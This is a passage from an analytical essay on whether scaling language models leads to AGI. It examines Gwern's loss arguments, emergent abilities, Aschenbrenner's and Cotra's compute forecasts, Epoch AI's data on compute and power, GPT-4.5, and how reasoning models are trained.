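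Gwern also seems to have mixed his units. He wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 uses natural logarithms. Using natural logarithms for both, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was only about 25%. This partly helps his case, because it means GPT-3 gained its new abilities from a smaller improvement than he thought.

Converting GPT-3's loss to bits per character reveals a bigger problem. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used had about 4.2 characters per token, so a loss of 1.73 per token is about 0.6 bits per character, slightly better than the 0.7 that Gwern gave for people. The comparison is rough, because the human figure comes from experiments on different text. But if it is roughly right, GPT-3 was already predicting text about as well as people do, even though it plainly wasn't as intelligent.

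Average loss can hide this kind of difference. GPT-3 had seen far more names, facts and stock phrases than any person, and its advantage in predicting those could offset its failures of logic. Gwern's own ice-cream example shows how little such failures add to the average loss. A model could therefore match human loss without having human abilities, so a single loss figure may be the wrong kind of target for AGI.

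### The missing step from loss to ability

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an unfinished draft, the blogger nostalgebraist, who signs as nost, reconstructs the enthusiasts' argument as four premises:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss could keep falling all the way to the irreducible level.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in human text would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
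4. Scaling makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

Nost accepts the first three and rejects the fourth. Even if a perfect text predictor would be an AGI, the useful abilities might appear after one more order of magnitude of compute or after a hundred. They might also depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure.

Enthusiasts replied that GPT-3 was already much smarter than GPT-2. Nost thought the evidence for this was weaker than it looked. A larger model that does better on a prompted test may be better at the task, or only better at identifying the task from the prompt. On most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on examples of each task. BERT-Large was often given more examples than GPT-3, so the comparison wasn't quite fair, but it suggested that many of the supposedly new abilities had already existed in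 much smaller models, and that GPT-3 had mainly made them easier to use.

Another blogger, janus, reported a case in the comments. GPT-3 sorted a list of five numbers correctly 28% of the time when given a plain description of the task, and 50% of the time when given ten examples. When janus presented the task in the style of Python documentation, with no examples, GPT-3 succeeded 76% of the time. The change of wording raised the score by more than many increases in model size would.

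Nost expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal", and no smarter than GPT-3 in any new way. GPT-5's gains in reasoning and mathematics are strong evidence against that forecast for LLMs in general. But GPT-5 was not built by pretraining alone, so its gains are weaker evidence against the objection to the fourth premise.

Other sceptics thought the obstacle was in the network itself. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* argues that transformers mostly interpolate between examples they have seen, and so struggle to find rules that hold outside them. For example, a model that fits points on the curve y = x² can do well between those points and still miss the rule. One piece of evidence was GPT-3's score of only 35% on conceptual physics questions, where guessing would give 25%. This argument at least proposes a mechanism, but a low score from one model couldn't show that the limit would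 last.

### Sudden abilities

Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plots the scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper against their loss. In most of the 11 task categories, scores improved along fairly straight lines when loss was on a logarithmic scale. In arithmetic and word-unscrambling, scores stayed flat among the smaller models, then rose steeply. On ANLI, a test built from questions that earlier models had got wrong, scores began to rise only with the full-sized GPT-3.

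If abilities can appear this way, a smooth loss curve is a poor guide to what the next model will do. Nost first claimed that such jumps were very rare, but added a correction after seeing early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tasks. On two of the four example tasks, performance rose suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called these jumps "emergent abilities", meaning abilities that appear only in larger models and so could not be forecast by extrapolating from smaller ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If an answer to an addition problem earns a mark only when every digit is right, the score can stay near zero while the model steadily gets better at each digit.

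In reply to nost, Janus had considered a task that takes 100 steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task in about 0.003% of attempts, compared with 37% at 99% per step and 90% at 99.9%. Nost answered that writing ordinary text also takes many steps, yet its quality improves gradually. One reason is that a paragraph can still be good with a slightly odd word in it, whereas one wrong digit makes a sum incorrect.

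Schaeffer's explanation removes much of the mystery but solves only part of the practical problem. People who want correct sums care about whole answers, which can go from useless to useful over a fairly small increase in scale. A developer can anticipate the change by measuring performance on the smaller steps, provided somebody knows what those steps are. They are easy to list for addition, but nobody has a comparable list for running a company or making a scientific discovery.

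Researchers have learned to make some narrower forecasts. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. This works best when the smaller models already succeed some of the time. When they all score at the level of guessing, as they first did on ANLI, there is no trend to extend. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* similarly argues that with noisy data, it is hard to tell where an S-shaped curve will turn until many results lie beyond the turn.

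Chinchilla provides some evidence for nost's fourth premise. Its perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles was 7.16, against 7.75 for Gopher, so its loss was about 4% lower. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that Chinchilla may have seen more of the test text during training. Alongside this small difference in loss, Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. A modest fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability, but perhaps not in the abilities that models most need to improve to reach AGI.

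### How the hypothesis answers the six questions

The strongest part of the scaling hypothesis was its advice to developers to train larger networks on more text, though Chinchilla later corrected the proportions. Its predictions of the loss were also easy to test, because a laboratory could write down the expected figure before a training run and find out within months whether it was right.

The scaling hypothesis only partly explained why scaling should lead to AGI. Gwern gave a reason why better prediction should require more understanding, and GPT-3 was some evidence for it, but nobody could say how much ability each further reduction in loss would bring. Nobody had set dates by which models should reach particular levels of reasoning, memory or ability to carry out long projects. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* came closest, but its author thought that a model could pass all the GPT-3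 benchmarks and still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

A sharp bend in the loss curve would have counted against the scaling hypothesis, but the lack of any particular ability would not have. Gwern challenged sceptics to name the specific task and number that would change their minds, but he didn't name a task that GPT-3's successors had to master for his own view to hold.

The target and the resources needed to reach it were the least settled parts of the plan. Gwern's multiple of 2.2 million is an estimate of the compute needed for human-level prediction, and it applies to AGI only if the two are the same. By the rough conversion above, GPT-3 may have reached human-level prediction without coming close to AGI. Nobody had worked out what level of loss would amount to AGI, or shown that any single level would, so a laboratory couldn't use the formulas to calculate how much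 compute to buy.

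## Situational Awareness and the compute needed for AGI

*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, put AGI around 2027, whereas Gwern's essay set no date. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner two months earlier, and he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay. The fund gave him a financial reason to want people to believe him. But he put numbers on most of his argument, and enough time has passed to check many of them.

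### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner defines AGI as an AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls this "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He thinks robotics might take longer, but that automated researchers would soon solve the remaining problems. He expects scaling, with additions, to produce models good enough to take over the research.

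Situational Awareness reached its 2027 estimate for AGI by counting orders of magnitude. The compute used for the largest training runs had been growing by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2 times, a year. Public estimates put training compute at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP (arithmetic operations) for GPT-2, about 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

Better algorithms had added roughly another half order of magnitude of effective compute a year. Aschenbrenner's best data came from nine years of progress on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. The rate for language models seemed similar, with wider error bars.

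Aschenbrenner also inferred some algorithmic progress from prices. GPT-4 launched at about the same price as GPT-3. By the Chinchilla rule, a model's parameter count should grow with the square root of its training compute, and the cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its parameter count. If the price stayed flat, better algorithms must have offset that growth, and so would account for about half of the total gain. The calculation is very naive, as he says, because a company can also cut its prices by accepting lower profits or running its chips more efficiently.

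His totals, in orders of magnitude, were:

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6 |

His best guess for the second period was five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. He describes the period as four years, but GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027 are nearly five years apart, so one order of magnitude a year does give roughly that figure.

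He then added "unhobbling", his term for removing practical limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. In 2024 LLMs had no long-term memory, couldn't operate a computer, and mostly answered without thinking first. He expected companies to fix these problems and turn chatbots into something like remote workers, who could join a company, learn how it works and spend weeks on a project.

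Finally, Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He argued that another 100,000-fold increase would probably produce models that outperform people with PhDs.

### Where the measurements stop

The compute figures for past models are estimates of compute that was actually used, though the estimate for GPT-4 has a fivefold range. The rate of algorithmic progress is a less precise measurement. Extending both to 2027 is extrapolation, which could prove wrong, but anyone can check it as the years pass.

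The school ages are an analogy, which Aschenbrenner admits is "highly imperfect". He says AI was developing about three times as fast as a child. At that pace, a 17-year-old in 2023 would be about 29 by the end of 2027, old enough to have a PhD and a job. But the age of 17 doesn't come from a measurement of GPT-4. The model beat most high-schoolers on exams but couldn't remember yesterday's conversation, which a preschooler can. We can't predict from an average of those abilities what another five orders of magnitude will add.

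The low end of the range in his own table also weakens the conclusion. There, effective compute grows by three orders of magnitude, well short of the 4.5 to 6 that separated GPT-2 from GPT-4. Another jump of that size would require growth close to his best guess.

Aschenbrenner's case for unhobbling relies partly on measurement and partly on analogy. In one experiment, people preferred a small model trained on human feedback to an untreated model more than 100 times larger. Aschenbrenner also says that letting a model reason step by step can improve its mathematics as much as a more than tenfold increase in compute. These gains are real, but they come from different tests, so they can't simply be multiplied together. A small model that people prefer to a much larger one may still know less physics. He recognises this problem and leaves unhobbling out of his totals.

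The largest possible gain Aschenbrenner described would come from letting models think for longer. GPT-4 could reason coherently for hundreds of tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens, about four orders of magnitude more, would correspond to months. In the board game Hex, researchers had found that 1.2 orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If the same ratio held for LLMs, the extra thinking could replace about three orders of magnitude of training compute. But Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so there was little reason to expect the same ratio for managing a project or writing a history book.

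### Cotra's biological anchors

Aschenbrenner extrapolated from GPT-4 without first estimating how much compute AGI needs. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, had tried to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Scott Alexander explains Cotra's method in *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra first estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much compute it would take to train a neural network that did as much, using 2020 methods. The answer was enormous, so she reduced it for later years to allow for better algorithms, and asked when somebody could afford it.

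Cotra didn't know which biological comparison was right, so she took a weighted average of several. The more moderate ones started from the brain and varied the length of the tasks an AI must learn to plan, from seconds to years. The most extreme one estimated the computation in the brains of all animals in evolutionary history. Alexander gives this as 10^45 FLOP, and says that it includes only nematodes because the other animals would add a negligible amount.

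Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), also on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks she was right that compute would drive progress and that researchers could express algorithmic improvements as a multiple of compute. But she expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7.

This error matters because the gap is large. Alexander estimates it at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in about 12. The real models are more complicated but just as sensitive to the growth rate. When John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, the date for AGI became 2030.

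Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% Cotra expected. She had relied mainly on one study of six image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't directly optimise for something nobody had built. Alexander explains that matching the 2012 system had become an easy task, and that algorithms improve much faster on tasks at the frontier. Cotra had acknowledged doing very little research on this part of the model.

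Correcting the growth rate makes the forecast look much better, but it doesn't show that the target was right. Nobody has built transformative AI, so nobody knows whether twelve orders of magnitude is too many or too few. Alexander says it's hard to tell whether averaging the anchors was a sound method or luck.

David Schneider-Joseph, whose objection Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, questioned Cotra's estimate that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. Cotra had based it partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they are very weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

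Another reader suspected that Cotra had unintentionally settled on a respectable date and then chosen numbers that led to it. The reader noted that when she later moved her forecast to 2040, she made about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. Alexander replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that she had little choice because there was only one usable study of algorithms. This is a fair defence of her growth rate, but it's less convincing for the anchors, where she had plenty of choice.

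Holden Karnofsky defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. But even as a bound, it was too confident. Alexander notes that Cotra gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as the median forecast of 2026.

### How far apart the targets are

In *Will scaling work?*, Dwarkesh Patel (2023), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, stages a debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic. The sceptic says scaling curves imply that an LLM would need 10^35 FLOP to write a scientific manuscript that readers couldn't tell from a human's. Patel treats that ability as the minimum for automating AI research.

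The supply of text would become a problem long before the supply of chips. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the Chinchilla results suggest using about 20 tokens per parameter. At those rates, a run of 10^35 FLOP would need about 6 × 10^17 tokens, about 40,000 times the 15 trillion Meta used for Llama 3. Patel's sceptic rounds the shortfall to five orders of magnitude and warns that people hear this as "five times".

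The believer in Patel's debate replies that models might generate their own training data, and argues that reinforcement learning can take over once a model solves a hard problem one time in a hundred. Patel thinks scaling will fail if no such method works. He still gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040.

Aschenbrenner and Cotra used very different methods to estimate the compute needed for AGI. Aschenbrenner's best guess is five orders of magnitude above GPT-4, taking GPT-4 as 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Alexander's account implies that Cotra's middle figure is twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3.

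| Estimate | What the compute should produce | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern, 2020 | Human-level text prediction | 7 × 10^29 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | An automated AI researcher | 2 × 10^30 |
| Patel's sceptic, 2023 | A paper that passes for a human's | 10^35 |
| Cotra, 2020, middle | Transformative AI | 10^35 |
| Cotra, 2020, evolution | Transformative AI | 10^45 |

Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, while Aschenbrenner's assume the better ones behind GPT-4. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, three years of progress would bring 10^35 down to about 4 × 10^33. That still leaves more than three orders of magnitude between Cotra's middle estimate and Aschenbrenner's. The match between the two figures of 10^35 isn't evidence for either, because they describe different achievements.

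Aschenbrenner responds to this uncertainty by saying people should spread it over orders of magnitude of compute instead of years, since AI is passing through them unusually quickly this decade. If someone gives equal odds to each of the roughly 20 orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and the evolution anchor, five orders of magnitude of progress would bring a 25% chance of AGI. This is high enough to take seriously, but far short of his claim elsewhere that AI is "on course for AGI by 2027". It also assumes that some amount of compute is enough for AGI.

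### The objection to extending the trend

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, published "AI scaling myths" soon after Aschenbrenner's essay. They see virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI. Like nost, they stress that a falling loss doesn't guarantee new abilities. If LLMs mostly learn tasks that occur in their training data, progress will stop once adding data no longer adds new tasks.

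They also argue that trends end without warning. Processor clock speeds rose for years, then levelled off in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases cost too much for too little benefit. Airliners stopped getting faster because airlines cared more about fuel. They thought LLM scaling might continue for another couple of orders of magnitude or might already be over, and that companies would decide when to stop on commercial grounds.

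Aschenbrenner had already answered the point about abilities in a footnote, citing the steady trend in coding performance that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such trends exist when somebody finds the right measure, but say the right measure is hard to find for tasks that combine several skills. An AI researcher's job combines several skills, so the coding trend is only a partial answer to their objection.

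A reader told Alexander that extrapolating upward trends has a shaky record. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that the record is pretty good, citing Moore's law, American GDP and solar panels. He added that if progress is equally likely to be slower than the trend, on it or faster, there is about a 66% chance of AGI within five to ten years. But that estimate depends on the trend leading to AGI, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. His examples are better evidence that the inputs will keep growing than that this growth will lead to AGI.

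### Have the resources arrived?

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected that by around 2026 the largest training cluster would cost tens of billions of dollars and need about one gigawatt of power and the equivalent of a million H100s (Nvidia's leading chip at the time). He expected the power requirement to rise to ten gigawatts around 2028 and 100 gigawatts around 2030, when a single cluster would cost over $1 trillion and use more than a fifth of America's electricity.

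Data centre construction has so far kept close to Aschenbrenner's schedule. In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts of power, according to a ranking by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is equivalent to growing 3.3 times a year, compared with the 3.2 Aschenbrenner assumed.

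Aschenbrenner also expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion by 2027. Epoch AI found that capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion in May 2026. He estimated the whole world's chip output in 2024 at the equivalent of 5 to 10 million H100s, and Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

He recommended natural gas for power, despite the technology companies' climate commitments. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard on a personal blog, notes that Meta later ordered ten gas plants for its planned Hyperion site, and that Microsoft and Chevron joined a five-gigawatt project in West Texas. But finishing power stations is harder than announcing orders for them, and the larger sites he forecast for 2028 don't exist yet.

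Algorithms have also kept pace. Their measured efficiency has grown about threefold a year, close to Aschenbrenner's figure of 3.2. Alexander used the threefold rate in his review of Cotra.

Individual training runs are harder to fit to Aschenbrenner's trend. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's rate, counted from GPT-4's release, would give about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, three times Grok 4. The shortfall may not be real, because companies no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but marks the figure as speculative.

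Still, a bigger data centre doesn't necessarily mean a bigger training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Running models for customers also takes a large share of the chips.

Developers also had reasons to hold back from training larger models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* reports that they put a lot of compute into finding better training methods before risking an expensive run. Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model, but testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that commercial pressure would favour smaller models, though they also expected training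 compute to keep growing.

### Data and money

Aschenbrenner wrote that there was "a very real chance" that a shortage of text would stall progress. Common Crawl, a large copy of the web, contained about 30 trillion tokens after basic removal of duplicates, and Llama 3 had already been trained on 15 trillion. Repeating the same text, he wrote, helps only up to a point. He was still optimistic because people learn from a textbook by thinking, discussing it and trying problems, while an LLM just processes it once, quickly. He expected companies to find a training method closer to the human one.

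Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that synthetic data could replace human text. Self-play worked for Go because a program can generate games and determine who won, but there is no equivalent score for a translation. They expected self-play to help in areas such as coding, but only rarely elsewhere.

A run of Grok 4's size would need about 40 trillion tokens if the developer used all the compute for pretraining in the Chinchilla proportions, by the same arithmetic as for Patel's figure. That is more than the 30 trillion in Common Crawl. The simplest version of pure scaling, in which every increase in compute brings a matching increase in new web text, is near its limit. Developers can still use text from outside Common Crawl, repeat text, train on images and video, or use the compute for reinforcement learning instead.

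Money has been less of a constraint than many people expected. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But this growth can't continue for long unless chip production increases a lot. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they can still grow by taking a larger share. Once they have most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply, and the capacity of newly sold chips has been rising by about 2.5 times a year.

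### What seemed feasible by 2030

Two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Epoch AI examined in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by the end of the decade. That run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch AI didn't predict that anyone would pay for it, or that the result would be AGI.

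The researchers estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow:

| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power, spread over several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Electrical power looked likely to be the first limit on training runs. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1's, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler number formats to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need a little over 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1's, or about six gigawatts.

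Longer training runs are the least certain of these savings. They have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI later found that runs might stop getting longer around 2027, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date by the time it's finished. If runs don't get any longer, the same calculation gives about 17 gigawatts.

The estimate has held up so far. In September 2025 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again judged that compute, investment, data and power could keep growing until 2030, and listed investor nervousness, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown. If Grok 4 is still the largest run at the end of 2026, training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. That is within the four- to sixfold annual growth Epoch AI has measured since 2020, but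 it leaves little room for another pause.

Even a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would not fully settle whether scaling can reach AGI, because estimates of the compute needed differ widely. If algorithms also became three times more efficient every year from 2023 to 2030, that run would be equivalent to about 4 × 10^32 FLOP with GPT-4's methods. That is about 200 times more than Aschenbrenner's target and 200 times less than Patel's.

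### The essay as a plan

Aschenbrenner set a clear target, an AI that does an AI researcher's job, which is more definite than "smarter than humans". He also said clearly what companies should build and which weaknesses they should fix. He was best on resources, as few supporters of scaling had gone into such detail about power stations, chip factories and gas wells.

His explanation of why all this should produce AGI was much weaker. His account of the growth in effective compute is based on data, but his case that it leads to an automated researcher relies on the school analogy and the hope that unhobbling will supply the rest. Developers have since given models long reasoning and much better tools, as he expected, but they haven't solved long-term memory, which he also listed. He suggested that very long prompts might be enough, because a model could learn about a company by reading, as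 a new employee does, but he gave no evidence that this would work over months.

His checkpoints have the same imbalance, because they are precise about the size and cost of clusters but vague about abilities, apart from the final claim about 2027, which is still a year from its deadline. His claims about clusters for 2026 have mostly held, and investment has exceeded his forecasts. But a company could meet every target for chips and electricity without getting any closer to an AI that can do a researcher's job.

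Aschenbrenner accepted that data might run out, that unhobbling might produce only "expert chatbots", or that the trends might break. He also argued that spending can't keep multiplying once clusters cost $1 trillion, so if this decade's scale-up doesn't produce AGI, it could be a long way off. This makes his view easier to test than Gwern's, although the test could take until the early 2030s. He didn't say what the companies should do if they have enormous data centres but no AGI by then.

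## GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models: two ways of spending more compute

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a public test of pure scaling. OpenAI trained it with roughly ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute but didn't teach it to reason at length before answering. By then OpenAI was also selling o1, which got most of its gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute. Outsiders could therefore compare how much models improved when the same company used extra compute in two different ways.

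### From Orion to GPT-4.5

OpenAI's code name for the larger model was Orion. In November 2024 The Information reported that employees who had tried it found it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it wasn't reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported within days that Google and Anthropic were also getting less than they had hoped from their newest models. Both reports relied on anonymous sources and described unfinished models.

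Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left it that year to start a rival lab, told Reuters the same month that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that chips keep improving but there is only one internet. That argument is about running out of text, so more compute might still help a company that had enough. Sutskever's change of mind was striking because he had been one of the earliest believers in scaling, though he now also ran a company with much less compute than OpenAI.

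When GPT-4.5 came out, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy explained that each half-step in a GPT version number stood for about ten times more pretraining compute. OpenAI published its scores beside those of GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
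| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 outscored GPT-4o on every test and answered far more factual questions correctly than o3-mini, as you would expect from a larger model. But o3-mini scored 50 percentage points higher in mathematics. GPT-4.5 cost 34 times as much per output token as o3-mini and 15 times as much as GPT-4o, yet people who compared it with GPT-4o preferred GPT-4.5's answers to everyday questions only 57% of the time. OpenAI announced in April that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer API, and did so in July.

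The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had been predicting diminishing returns from scaling since 2022, called GPT-4.5 a "nothing burger". He took it as evidence that pure scaling had failed, since one of the richest laboratories had built a much larger model that still reasoned unreliably and made things up. He had long argued that scaling laws are generalisations from past experiments and are not guaranteed to continue.

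### Was GPT-4.5 below the trend?

GPT-4.5 could disappoint users even if the scaling law still held. By the 2020 formula, ten times more compute lowers the loss, which users never see, by only about 11%. Karpathy wrote that everything about GPT-4.5 was a little better, in ways that were hard to point to. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, called the model proof that scaling could continue.

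*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how well GPT-4.5 should have performed. It fits the relationship between earlier models' pretraining compute and their performance, then applies it to an estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. As a check, it starts from GPT-4's performance and adds the gain expected from the increase in effective compute, assuming algorithms become four times as efficient each year. The two methods give very similar predictions.

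The assumption about algorithms makes the test harder to pass. Two years of algorithmic progress at the assumed rate, combined with ten times more physical compute, would give GPT-4.5 about 150 times GPT-4's effective compute. On the same assumption, GPT-4 had about 3,000 times as much as GPT-3. In orders of magnitude, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was a little under two-thirds as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. People were right to expect a noticeable improvement, but not one as large as the previous jump.

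Epoch AI's Capabilities Index can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The original GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, a gain of 11.4 points. GPT-4 led a GPT-3.5 model from 2023 by 13.2 points. On this evidence, GPT-4.5 was roughly the improvement one would expect from its version number.

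It's much less clear that the extra compute was responsible. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released seven weeks later at a small fraction of the price, scores 137.5. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, scores 137.1. Its published size and amount of training text imply that its pretraining used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than even the low estimate for GPT-4.

Those models benefited from two years of better methods, and DeepSeek says it borrowed techniques from its own reasoning model for the March version, so their performance doesn't reflect pretraining alone either. But they show that GPT-4.5's size gave it little advantage over cheaper models of the same age. Marcus was right that making a model larger had become an expensive way to improve it, though he was wrong if he meant that a larger model was no longer better.

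OpenAI seems to have reached a similar view about cost. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than the one before it. OpenAI used a smaller model and put more effort into post-training. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

Transformer describes the choice as a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference. Companies didn't have enough chips to train much larger models while also running experiments and serving customers, and few had enough in one place for a very large training run. A company with unlimited chips might have done all three, so the decision to build a smaller GPT-5 doesn't prove that OpenAI thought larger models were useless. But if GPT-4.5 had been a dramatic success, OpenAI would presumably have found a way to turn it into a reasoning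 model and sell that.

### How the reasoning models work

OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024, the full version in December, and o3 the following April. Each began as a pretrained LLM. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to make it better at writing out a long chain of reasoning, usually hidden from the user, before answering.

OpenAI has not published the training method, but DeepSeek described a similar one for its R1 model in January 2025. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a competition mathematics question, and the training software compares each attempt's score with their average.

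Suppose that the model makes eight attempts, two of which are right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. DeepSeek's method subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

advantage = (score − average) / standard deviation

The right attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The software raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones. It doesn't have to identify which steps of the reasoning were good, because helpful steps turn up more often in successful attempts and the average effect adds up over many problems.

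If all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model must therefore get some attempts right before reinforcement learning can raise its success rate. Its initial ability comes from earlier training, mainly pretraining.

In DeepSeek's experiment, the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had given it examples of long reasoning to copy. It started checking its work and backtracking when an approach failed, because attempts that did so were more likely to end with the right answer.

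Developers can spend still more inference compute by having a trained reasoning model attempt a problem many times and then choosing one answer. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of problems on the 2024 AIME with one attempt each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

The reasoning models' accuracy also rose fairly smoothly as OpenAI multiplied the compute for either reinforcement learning or answering questions. OpenAI said it used about ten times as much compute to train o3's reasoning as o1's, and o3 was better at mathematics, programming and the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. Supporters of scaling could reasonably say that they had found two new quantities to scale.

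### Ord's estimate of the costs

In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford who also studies the economics of AI, examined how much each kind of scaling contributes to the improvement from a base model to a reasoning model. He found that reinforcement learning gives a notable improvement even when answers stay the same length, but that the larger gain comes from the model's new ability to make good use of much longer answers, about 30 times longer in his example.

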